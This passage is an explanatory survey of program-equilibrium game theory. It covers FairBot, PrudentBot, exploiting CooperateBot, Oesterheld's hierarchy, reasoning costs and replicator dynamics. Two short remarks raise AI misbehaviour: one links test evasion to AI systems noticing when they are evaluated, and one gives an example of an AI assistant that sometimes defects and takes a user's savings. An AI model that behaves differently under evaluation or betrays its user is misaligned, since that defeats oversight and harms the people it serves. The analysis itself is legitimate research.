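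The threshold at caution 1 follows from the rule for reacting to beliefs. Below full transparency, every belief assigns some probability to each of the eight programs. Every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of them, so the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with never reaches 1. Those seven programs therefore always defect, even when the signal reveals almost everything about the opponent.

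The single threshold at each level of caution also depends on the unproved assumption that DUPOC finds no proof and defects against DBot and EBot. The results above, including DUPOC's entry in the first table, rely on this assumption. Whether it holds depends on the same open problem about proof lengths as DUPOC's action against CupodTrollBot. If DUPOC does find a proof, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency.

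A larger limitation is that Duclaux and colleagues chose the eight programs by hand, and other programs could make better use of the same beliefs. The transparency level measures what one program drawn at random from the belief would reveal, but the programs receive all the probabilities. No two of the eight behave the same way against all eight opponents, so with the behavioural signal, each produces a different belief at any level above 0. A player could therefore submit a version of CliqueBot that cooperates only when it receives exactly the belief its own copy would produce. Two such programs would be a cooperative equilibrium even at a transparency level of 0.01.

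## Detecting and exploiting an unconditional cooperator

When programs can read each other's full code, CooperateBot is easy to exploit, but FairBot cooperates with it and earns 2 when it could have defected and earned 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this FairBot's main fault and designed a program called PrudentBot to correct it.

### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot keeps FairBot's test and adds another, which concerns how the opponent acts towards DefectBot:

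```
PrudentBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves that opponent_code returns C
          on input my_own_code
       and PA+1 proves that opponent_code returns D
          on input DefectBot's code: return C
    else: return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. The second test is meant to detect programs that would cooperate with anyone.

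CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and earns 3, while CooperateBot earns 0. BusyCooperator also earns 0, although its text looks different. DefectBot fails the first test, so PrudentBot and DefectBot both defect and earn 1 each.

FairBot passes the second test, since PA+1 can prove that it defects against DefectBot. Each program then cooperates if PA proves that the other will, as with two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate. FairBot searches only in PA, but PA can show that PrudentBot's second test succeeds. The proof that PrudentBot finds in PA+1 is a finite text, and PA can confirm that it follows the rules of PA+1 without accepting the extra axiom.

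Two PrudentBots also cooperate with each other. PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, by the same argument as for FairBot, so each PrudentBot passes the other's second test. Each passes the first test by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot earns as much as FairBot against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and 1 more against CooperateBot.

The second test needs a stronger proof system than the first. If both used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and its own copies, because PA can't prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. Using PA+1 for both wouldn't restore cooperation between copies. Proving that a copy defects against DefectBot would then require proving that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1, like PA, can't prove its own consistency.

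Barasz and colleagues note that the second test could safely use a much stronger proof system, since the first test alone prevents exploitation. PrudentBot would then cooperate with more programs. One example is a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. Proving that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, so the original PrudentBot can't prove this and defects. With PA+2 in the second test, PrudentBot would cooperate. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan concluded that players have to coordinate on proof systems, because it is hard for others to prove things about a program that uses too strong a system.

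Like FairBot, PrudentBot isn't strictly a program, because its proof searches have no limit. Limiting the length of proofs creates a new difficulty for the second test because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, PrudentBot can then only raise the limit, not move to a stronger proof system. Whether PrudentBot can prove within k characters that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot depends on the same open problem about proof lengths as DUPOC's action against CupodTrollBot.

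The ε-grounded FairBot causes a different problem because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot, which would have cooperated. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* relaxes the second test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.9, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate and earn 2 each. If θ = 0.99, PrudentBot defects and does no better than DefectBot would. CooperateBot still fails this test if θ is set a little lower, since it defects against DefectBot with probability 0.

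### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts towards DefectBot, although DefectBot takes no part in the match. Barasz and colleagues prove that their kind of proof-based program needs such a check to provably cooperate with FairBot while exploiting CooperateBot. Let X be a program whose action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent acts towards X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

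To see why, we can write X's rule as F(p), where p is the statement "the opponent cooperates with X". For FairBot, F(p) is "PA proves p". In general, F can combine several claims about what PA proves, and p appears only inside such claims.

1. Against CooperateBot, p is true by inspection of the code. So X cooperates with CooperateBot exactly when F(true) holds.
2. Against FairBot, p is the statement "FairBot cooperates with X". By FairBot's code, this is equivalent to "PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot".
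3. We assumed that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so it also proves p.
4. PA now proves that p is equivalent to "true". Swapping one statement for another that PA proves equivalent doesn't change the result of F, so PA proves that X acts the same way towards FairBot as towards CooperateBot.
5. Since PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

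X checks only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it, and both FairBot and CooperateBot do. These two opponents differ in how they act towards other programs, which PrudentBot checks.

The theorem shows that if a program X defects against CooperateBot without consulting a third program, then PA can't prove that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when it has such a proof, so it defects against X. X gains 1 by defecting against CooperateBot, but earns at most 1 against FairBot, where it could have earned 2.

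### Would it still cooperate if I defected?

Oesterheld observed in the interview that a program deciding whether to exploit its opponent would ideally find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. The relevant difference between CooperateBot and a second FairBot is that only CooperateBot would. But a deterministic program takes only one action against a given opponent, so if it cooperates, the question is about a defection that never happens.

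The implication "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" can be true even when my opponent would respond to a defector by defecting. In ordinary logic, the implication is true whenever I cooperate, because its condition is then false. For example, two FairBots provably cooperate with each other, so PA proves of each that if it defects, the other cooperates. But if a player replaced one of them with DefectBot, the other would defect.

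Oesterheld and Filan considered a program that uses the implication anyway. Here is one way to write it:

```
TwoSearchBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "if I defect, my opponent cooperates": return D
    if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates": return C
    return D
```

TwoSearchBot defects against CooperateBot, earning 3, but cooperates with itself. Two copies take the same action, so for them the first implication amounts to "I cooperate". If PA proved this, TwoSearchBot would defect and PA would have proved something false, so the first search fails. The second implication is trivial for two copies, so both cooperate.

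TwoSearchBot and FairBot, however, defect against each other. Suppose PA could prove that TwoSearchBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot would then provably cooperate, which would make the first implication provable, and TwoSearchBot would defect. So no such proof exists, and FairBot defects. TwoSearchBot also defects, because it cooperates only after proving that its own cooperation guarantees its opponent's. Oesterheld suspected this sort of difficulty, since predicting that such a program will cooperate involves proving that its first search finds no proof.

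Filan pointed out that a program can't easily simulate its opponent playing against "a version of me that defects", because an edited copy is a different program, and an opponent that reads code can react to the edit. Overwriting the result in memory might work in special cases, but he doubted that it was the right test even there. Oesterheld noted that the question becomes clearer if the rules let programs run each other without reading the code. One could then replace every call to the program with the action D and see what the opponent does. In a repeated game, a player can defect once, say in round 20, and see whether the opponent retaliates.

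PrudentBot avoids these difficulties by using an easier test, which is whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld called this test "hacky", and it can go wrong in both directions. A program that defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with everyone else passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns 2 when it could have defected and earned 3. A FairBot with one added line that makes it cooperate with the exact text of DefectBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects. The altered FairBot then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too. Both earn 1, whereas an ordinary FairBot and PrudentBot would have earned 2 each.

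Programmers can add other checks, such as defecting against any opponent that never uses its input. No such check will catch every constant program, because constancy is undecidable. Filan also warned that each addition makes a program more complicated, and so harder for others to prove things about.

### The case for exploiting CooperateBot

Binmore thought that a rational player should not assume that everyone else is rational. He compared a player who makes this assumption to the "unlucky" bridge expert, who usually loses but explains that his play would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Barasz and colleagues quote his conclusion that rational behaviour "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". CooperateBot plays about as badly as possible, since it earns 0 against any opponent that reads its code and exploits it.

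Barasz and colleagues warn readers who like FairBot's refusal to exploit CooperateBot that it is too easy to think of CooperateBot as a trusting person. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. Barasz and colleagues add that if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it might be worth negotiating with.

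Philosophers had argued about the same point two decades earlier. David Gauthier recommended conditional cooperation, cooperating with those who will cooperate in return. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, replaced this with reciprocal cooperation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as cooperating only if the other player would cooperate if you did and would defect if you didn't. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so a reciprocal cooperator defects against it. It isn't clear what either strategy, taken literally, would do against itself, so Danielson had to write programs that only approximate them. His reciprocal cooperator did as well as his conditional cooperator against either of these programs and against unconditional defectors. It did better against unconditional cooperators, by the same margin that separates PrudentBot from FairBot.

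In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) illustrates the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only for customers who bargain for it. Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson answered that, in a society, treating unconditional cooperators well helps them survive and so also sustains the defectors who exploit them, just as sparing rabbits sustains the foxes that eat them.

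Philipps rejects this once real people replace the rabbits. The corresponding policy would be to eliminate careless people to deprive profiteers of their income, and he thinks a state that followed such reasoning would have given up any claim to be a moral body. He denies that Danielson's arithmetic settles how we should treat people, but his objection does not challenge the arithmetic itself.

Part of the disagreement is about what the payoffs include. Barasz and colleagues point out that someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus. Suppose a player values each point that goes to the opponent as much as w points of their own. Against CooperateBot, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting 3, so exploitation is attractive only if w is below one half. The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to reflect such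 concerns already. But Gauthier argued that a moral player sometimes holds back even when the final payoffs favour exploitation, and no adjustment of the payoffs can express that.

### Oesterheld's hierarchy

A player can also have a purely strategic reason not to exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld described a player who submits a program chosen at random from an infinite list. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Level 1 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with level 0, level 2 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with level 1, and so on.

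Suppose the player submits level n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε = 0.05. Level 0 then has a probability of 5%, level 1 has 4.75%, and each later level is 95% as likely as the one before. An opponent that meets CooperateBot can read its code and knows that defecting is safe in this match. But level 1 runs the opponent's program against CooperateBot and defects if the result is D. The decision to exploit CooperateBot therefore affects two possible matches:

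- It gains 1 if the player has submitted level 0, which is worth 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on average.
- It loses 2 if the player has submitted level 1, because level 1 defects instead of cooperating. This costs 0.0475 × 2 = 0.095.

The same comparison applies to defecting against any other level, so the best reply is to cooperate with all of them and earn 2. This works as long as ε is below one half. The list can't have a highest level, because no program would punish a defection against that level.

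PrudentBot does badly here because it defects against level 0, which makes level 1 defect against it. PrudentBot then finds no proof that level 1 cooperates, so it defects too, which makes level 2 defect, and so on. It earns 3 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.10, the same as DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with every level and earns 2.

If both players randomise in this way, every program they might submit cooperates with every other, because each test leads to a test one level lower until one reaches a CooperateBot. Neither player can expect more than 2 by submitting any other program, so this is an equilibrium. It includes CooperateBot, unlike equilibria where each player submits a single program.

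### Opponents with no strategy behind them

Oesterheld doubts that the hierarchy is a reason to cooperate with everything that looks like CooperateBot. Most things a program might meet are inanimate, and nobody made them with this game in mind. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock just because it happens to have the word "cooperate" written on it. Filan made the same point about his water bottle, although he admitted that its designers had thought about how people would use it.

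More generally, exploiting CooperateBot gains 1 in every match against an unconditional cooperator and loses 2 in every match against a program that would have rewarded sparing it. If other opponents treat exploiters and non-exploiters alike, exploitation raises the average payoff when unconditional cooperators are more than twice as common as programs that reward sparing them. In a field with 10% CooperateBots and 1% level 1 programs, it gains 0.10 per match and loses 0.02. In Oesterheld's hierarchy, the two kinds of program are almost equally common, so exploitation lowers the average payoff.

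Whether to exploit a CooperateBot depends on who wrote it. Oesterheld guessed that about 30% of the entries in a tournament might fundamentally fail to work and that very few would use sophisticated tests involving CooperateBot, so he would try to exploit CooperateBots there. But if he knew that someone who had published on program equilibrium wrote a CooperateBot, he would suspect that another program was checking how his program treated it.

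He imagined a tournament in which each program learns who wrote its opponent and adjusts its behaviour to suit. Filan objected that two programs might judge the situation differently, and one might be wrong. Programs that rely on proofs would have a further problem, since each would need to prove how the other had classified it.

### Using constant programs as probes

Level 1 of the hierarchy and PrudentBot's second test both use a constant program as a probe. They run or analyse the opponent against a program whose behaviour is certain, so only the opponent's reaction is in doubt. The test's designer decides how to interpret that reaction. For example, TrollBot, described by Barasz and colleagues, uses the same probe as PrudentBot but rewards the opposite result. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise defects.

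The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against three opponents that use probes.

| | Against TrollBot | Against level 1 | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

CooperateBot does better than the others against TrollBot but worse against PrudentBot. FairBot passes both the level 1 and PrudentBot tests because it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

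*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post of August 2026, describes an attempt to base cooperation on a probe alone. A program would cooperate with "nice" programs, meaning those that don't try to exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. If a simple test could certify niceness, nice programs could recognise each other without the long chains of simulations that the ε-grounded FairBot produces. In the first version of the test, the program runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the result is C, as level 1 does. The ε-grounded FairBot passes after two nested calls.

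The post then gives a program that defeats this test:

```
AntiProbeBot(opponent_code):
    try: return the action of opponent_code on an empty input
    if this causes an error: return D
```

CooperateBot ignores its input, so it returns C even when that input is empty. AntiProbeBot copies this C and passes the test. In the real match, AntiProbeBot faces the testing program, which tries to run its input and fails when the input is empty. AntiProbeBot then defects and earns 3, while the testing program cooperates and earns 0.

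This trick wouldn't work against every probe. BusyCooperator, for instance, counts the characters in its input and might produce an error if it received none, so AntiProbeBot would defect and fail the test. But disguising the probe better doesn't solve the problem, because a program that defects only against the exact text of the testing program will pass every test of this kind without having to recognise the probe. The post concludes that the opponent can always distinguish a test against a naive program from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues connect this weakness of tests with the concern that AI systems may notice when someone is evaluating them.

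The same weakness harms PrudentBot much less. A program that recognises DefectBot can pass the second test, but PrudentBot still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself. A misleading probe can at worst make PrudentBot miss a chance to earn more, whereas the forum post's program relied on the probe for its safety.

An opponent may treat a probe differently from the program running the test, even when the probe isn't a constant program. Barasz and colleagues define JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot takes the same action as FairBot against every opponent. But JustBot checks only how its opponent treats FairBot, so a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against all others earns 3 against JustBot.

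### Editing the opponent instead of testing it

The forum post's second attempt drops the separate probe. The testing program copies the opponent's code, replaces each call that runs the testing program with the value C, and checks whether the edited code can still return D. If it can't, the testing program cooperates. In effect, the opponent still gets the testing program's real code as input, but running that code always returns C, as CooperateBot would. The ε-grounded FairBot passes because both of its branches now return C.

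The edit can make the test misleading if it replaces too many calls. Suppose the opponent runs the testing program against DefectBot and cooperates only if the testing program cooperates. This opponent is a version of TrollBot that runs programs instead of searching for proofs. If the edit replaces that call with C, the opponent cooperates in the test, but in the real match the call returns D and the opponent defects. The post's remedy is to replace only those calls in which the testing program would be playing the opponent itself. The rules would also have to stop opponents from copying or renaming the testing program to hide such calls.

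Even then, two problems remain. First, the testing program never runs its opponent in the ordinary way, so when it examines its own copy, it finds no calls to replace. It can't establish that the copy is nice, and the two defect against each other. Second, the test can pass a program that later defects. Suppose a program simulates its opponent for at most one second, copies the result if there is one, and defects if time runs out. It passes the test because nothing slow is left after the edit. In a real match the simulation may take too long, and the program then defects against the opponent that has just certified it. The program meets the definition of nice, but it can't always determine that its opponent is cooperating.

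### No program is best against every opponent

TrollBot suggests that whatever a program does well, some opponent could punish it for. Barasz and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Take any program X, and let the opponent be the following:

```
ExceptBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == code of X: return D
    else: return C
```

X earns at most 1 against ExceptBot, while DefectBot earns 3. If X is DefectBot, a copy with an extra space in its code earns 3. So X is not the best program to submit against ExceptBot, and since X could be any program, no program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues note that Luca Anderlini and David Canning had found similar obstacles to optimal play for machines that read each other's code.

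No program is best against all opponents even when those opponents respond only to behaviour, rather than comparing texts as ExceptBot does. This holds at least for the proof-based programs that Barasz and colleagues study. If two of these programs ever act differently towards a program in the class, then another program in the class cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and yet another does the reverse. Each of the two therefore earns more than the other against some opponent.

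Another obstacle is that some opponents are too hard to predict. WaitFairBot(K) cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+K is consistent. PA+K is PA with K successive consistency axioms, each stating that the system before it is consistent. FairBot and PrudentBot look for a proof in PA that WaitFairBot(K) will cooperate. Such a proof would also show that PA+K is consistent, which PA can't do, so they defect. A stronger proof system would work only up to some larger K. According to Barasz and colleagues, every program in their class that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(K) once K is large enough. CooperateBot reaches it for every K because it doesn't need to predict its opponent.

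Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, which are constant programs and programs such as FairBot that base their actions on predictions of what others do. They don't expect programs like TrollBot and JustBot to arise naturally, although they could not turn this expectation into a formal standard. The expectation is less convincing for opponents who know the theory. A player who adopts Oesterheld's hierarchy will sometimes submit a program that punishes PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot, and has good reason to, because the hierarchy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

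## Constant programs in populations, and the cost of reading code

CooperateBot cannot be part of an equilibrium in which each player submits a single program, because the opponent would exploit it and its owner would then switch to DefectBot. In a large population, however, a program plays against whatever someone else happened to submit. If most people submit FairBots, CooperateBot earns 2 in most of its matches, the same as a FairBot. If reading code costs anything, CooperateBot can earn more than a FairBot.

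### CooperateBots among FairBots

Suppose that a population contains CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots in shares c, d and f, and that each program meets an opponent drawn at random. With the usual payoffs, they expect

CooperateBot: 2c + 2f

DefectBot: 3c + d + f = 1 + 2c

FairBot: 2c + d + 2f = 2 − d.

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of how such a population changes. A program with share x gains or loses share at the rate

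dx/dt = x × (the program's payoff − the population's average payoff).

Programs that earn more than average spread, and a program that is absent at the start never appears.

CooperateBot earns more than DefectBot when f, FairBot's share of the population, is above one half. The same condition holds in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with tit for tat in FairBot's place. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), which draws on a book by the mathematician Karl Sigmund, uses the ratio of what a player gives up by cooperating to what the other player gains. If the share of reciprocators starts above this ratio, the defectors die out, leaving reciprocators and some unconditional cooperators. Here, a cooperator gives up 1 and the opponent gains 2, so the ratio is one half.

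In the program game, DefectBot dies out even if FairBots start below one half, as long as all three programs are present. FairBot earns d more than CooperateBot, so the ratio of FairBots to CooperateBots rises while any DefectBots remain. FairBot also earns f − c more than DefectBot. Once FairBots outnumber CooperateBots, they earn more than both constant programs, and their share rises until the DefectBots are gone. The population ends with more than half FairBots and the rest CooperateBots. Everyone then earns 2, so the shares stop changing.

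The surviving CooperateBots depend on the FairBots. If chance pushed the CooperateBots' share above one half, a newly arrived DefectBot would earn more than 2 and spread. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied the effect of chance in the repeated game, using finite populations with mutation. The populations moved from constant defection to tit for tat, then to constant cooperation, and back to constant defection.

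### A charge for each level of reasoning

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked what happens when each level of reasoning in a player's program lowers that player's payoff by a small amount ε. Constant programs have no levels, and FairBot has one, for its proof search. PrudentBot has two, because its second test, of how the opponent treats DefectBot, assumes that PA is consistent, which is itself a claim about what PA can prove.

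The table gives the payoff of the program in each row after the charge.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 − ε | 1 − ε | 2 − ε | 2 − ε |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 − 2ε | 1 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |

The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets mutual cooperation with one level of reasoning instead of two. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, which gets mutual cooperation without any reasoning. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is also DefectBot. Two FairBots are an equilibrium when reasoning doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but any reduction gives each player a reason to switch to CooperateBot.

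If players can choose only among these four programs and each submits just one, two DefectBots are the only equilibrium. Garrabrant believed this remains true when players can submit any of the proof-based programs that Barasz and colleagues studied. It would follow if every program that cooperates with another program of the same depth also cooperates with some program one level shallower, because the other player could then save ε by switching to the shallower program. He didn't prove this.

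The flat charge is a simplification, because FairBot loses ε even against CooperateBot, whose cooperation takes only a line or two to prove. A charge based on proof length would be smaller in that match, but CooperateBot would keep its advantage among FairBots, which must find longer proofs about each other.

### The equilibrium that contains CooperateBot

Cooperation returns when players randomise over programs. Suppose the opponent submits CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f and PrudentBot with probability p, and never DefectBot. The expected payoffs are

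CooperateBot: 2(c + f) = 2 − 2p

FairBot: 2 − ε

PrudentBot: 3c + 2f + 2p − 2ε = 2 + c − 2ε.

A player will randomise over all three only if they earn the same. CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same when p = ε/2, and FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same when c = ε. This leaves f = 1 − 3ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the figures are:

| Program | Probability | Payoff before the charge | Charge | Payoff after the charge |
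|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.10 | 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| FairBot | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| PrudentBot | 0.05 | 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.90 = 2.10 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Defection happens only when a PrudentBot meets a CooperateBot, in 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1% of matches. Each player's expected payoff is 1.90, the same as two FairBots would earn against each other. A random program that ignores its input also avoids the cost of reading code, but FairBot and PrudentBot can't prove that it will cooperate, so they defect against it. If it cooperates with probability x, its expected payoff is 1.20 − x, which is less than DefectBot's.

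PrudentBot's second level lowers its payoff by an extra ε but gains 1 against each CooperateBot, so it breaks even when the opponent is a CooperateBot with probability ε. Submitting CooperateBot instead of FairBot saves ε but loses 2 against each PrudentBot, so it breaks even when the opponent is a PrudentBot with probability ε/2.

Garrabrant compared this to the problem of who bears the burden of punishment. Someone who submits CooperateBot benefits from the FairBots that keep DefectBot out, without doing any of their reasoning. Submitting FairBot in turn leaves others to punish CooperateBots. PrudentBot can sustain itself because its gains from CooperateBots offset the burden of its second level. It therefore doesn't need an endless series of further programs to punish FairBots, punish those who fail to punish FairBots, and so on.

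*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) finds a similar balance in games where one player can pay to simulate the other. In its example, Alice must decide whether to let an AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble, the company behind it, each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can decline the offer, trust the assistant without simulating it, or pay $7,000 to simulate it first.

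In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble makes the assistant defect 7% of the time. Simulation then saves Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, exactly what the simulation costs. She trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and otherwise simulates, which leaves Bobble with an average of $25,000 whether the assistant cooperates or defects. Over a wide range of prices, making simulation more expensive makes Bobble defect more often but doesn't change Alice's probability of blind trust, because that probability only has to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble doesn't pay for simulations. In Garrabrant's model both players pay for reasoning, so the probability of playing CooperateBot rises with the price.

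### Two bad equilibria, and a test against other programs

Garrabrant proved that when ε is below 1/4, the game with these four programs has exactly two other equilibria. Each player expects only 1 in both:

- Both players always submit DefectBot.
- Both submit FairBot with probability ε and DefectBot otherwise. FairBot costs ε and gains 1 when it meets another FairBot, which happens with probability ε, so it earns no more than DefectBot.

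The cooperative equilibrium lasts until ε reaches 1/3, where DefectBot's payoff of 1 + 2ε equals the others' payoff of 2 − ε. When ε is between 1/4 and 1/3, there is also an equilibrium that uses all four programs.

He also proved that the cooperative mixture remains an equilibrium when players can submit any program in Barasz and colleagues' class. PrudentBot makes the best possible move against each program in the mixture, so no program with two or more levels can earn more. The only programs without levels are the two constant ones. A one-level program could earn more only by defecting against CooperateBot while maintaining mutual cooperation with FairBot.

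No one-level program X can do this. If one did, PA+1 could prove that X treats FairBot and CooperateBot differently. But if PA proved its own inconsistency, it would also prove that all of FairBot's searches succeed, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with everyone, as CooperateBot does. With only one level of reasoning, X would then treat the two alike.

This argument can also be formalized in PA+1. Since PA+1 proves that X treats them differently, it would also prove that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove unless it is inconsistent, so no such X exists.

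### Why the shares cycle

A population doesn't necessarily end up at a given equilibrium. Garrabrant simulated populations of the four programs in which each type grew in proportion to its numbers and its payoff. With small steps, this amounts to replicator dynamics.

A population of DefectBots is stable. If a share f of FairBots enters, each FairBot earns 1 + f − ε and each DefectBot earns 1, so FairBots spread only if f is above ε. A mixture with f = ε is unstable, because a small increase in either program's share gives that program the higher payoff.

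The cooperative mixture is also unstable, but for a different reason. The table shows payoffs for ε = 0.1 at four stages of a cycle. A share of zero means that a program is present but too rare to affect the payoffs, and DefectBots are this rare at every stage.

| Shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot | CooperateBot earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns | DefectBot earns | Next change |
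|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | CooperateBots spread |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | PrudentBots spread |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | CooperateBots decline |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | FairBots replace PrudentBots |

PrudentBot overtakes FairBot when the share of CooperateBots passes 10%, while DefectBot does so only at 45%. PrudentBots therefore usually reduce the CooperateBots' share before DefectBots can profit from them.

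Garrabrant found by simulation that a small disturbance of the cooperative mixture spirals slowly outwards, but he didn't prove it. The replicator equation confirms it. Compared with FairBot, CooperateBot earns ε − 2p more and PrudentBot earns c − ε more, so without DefectBots,

dc/dt = c(ε − 2p − m) and dp/dt = p(c − ε − m),

where m = c(ε − 2p) + p(c − ε) is the population average on the same scale. Close to c = ε and p = ε/2, small deviations circle the equilibrium while growing at a rate of ε²/4. With ε = 0.1, they grow by about 19% on each turn, which is why the spiral is slow.

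He also simulated populations that started with all four programs. For small ε, almost all of them entered a large cycle and spent most of the time as nearly all FairBots, with very few DefectBots. The range of starting points that led to universal defection shrank as ε fell. In a second simulation, newcomers arrived one at a time and permanently adopted the program that earned the most against the existing population. Unless FairBots and PrudentBots were very rare at the start, the newcomers' choices shifted over time between CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and none chose DefectBot.

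### Eight programs that read for free

Duclaux and colleagues studied populations in which programs can read code without losing any payoff. They used the eight programs and the payoffs from their transparency experiments (3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0), but let each program read its opponent's full code.

They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corners of the full set of equilibria, which fall into three groups. In the table, the two players can use any mixtures from the same row, whether identical or different.

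| Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | DUPOC alone |
| | | 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DUPOC |
| | | 1/3 DUPOC, 2/3 TitForTatBot |
| | | 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/9 DUPOC, 2/9 TitForTatBot |
| 11/18 | 1.5 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot |
| 0 | 0 | DefectBot alone |
| | | 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot |

(The four mixtures with full cooperation form one group, as do the two without any, so there are 4 × 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 21 pairs.)

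CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot all cooperate with each other, so each earns 2 in any mixture of the three. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it earns more than 2 if CooperateBot's share is above two thirds. At least a third of the opponents must therefore be conditional programs to keep DefectBot from earning more than the cooperators. This minimum share is again the cost-to-benefit ratio, because a program that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its opponent's by 3.

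TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. This keeps out DefectBot but not OBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with OBot, and OBot earns 3. DUPOC defects against both OBot and DefectBot, so in every fully cooperative equilibrium each player must play DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9.

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, half the programs are CooperateBots, a third are OBots, and a sixth are EBots. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and OBot and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. CooperateBot's expected payoff is 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/6 = 1.5, and the other two programs have the same expected payoff. Both programs in a pair cooperate only when two CooperateBots meet (probability 1/4), a CooperateBot meets an OBot (1/3), or two EBots meet (1/36), for a total probability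 of 11/18.

The limit in the last row of the table comes from CooperateBot, which earns 2 against OBot and −1 against DefectBot. If more than a third of the programs were OBots, a player could therefore gain by submitting CooperateBot.

### Which populations survived

Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations of the eight programs. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. CooperateBot survived in 962 of them, almost always alongside both DUPOC and TitForTatBot:

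| Surviving programs | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 955 |
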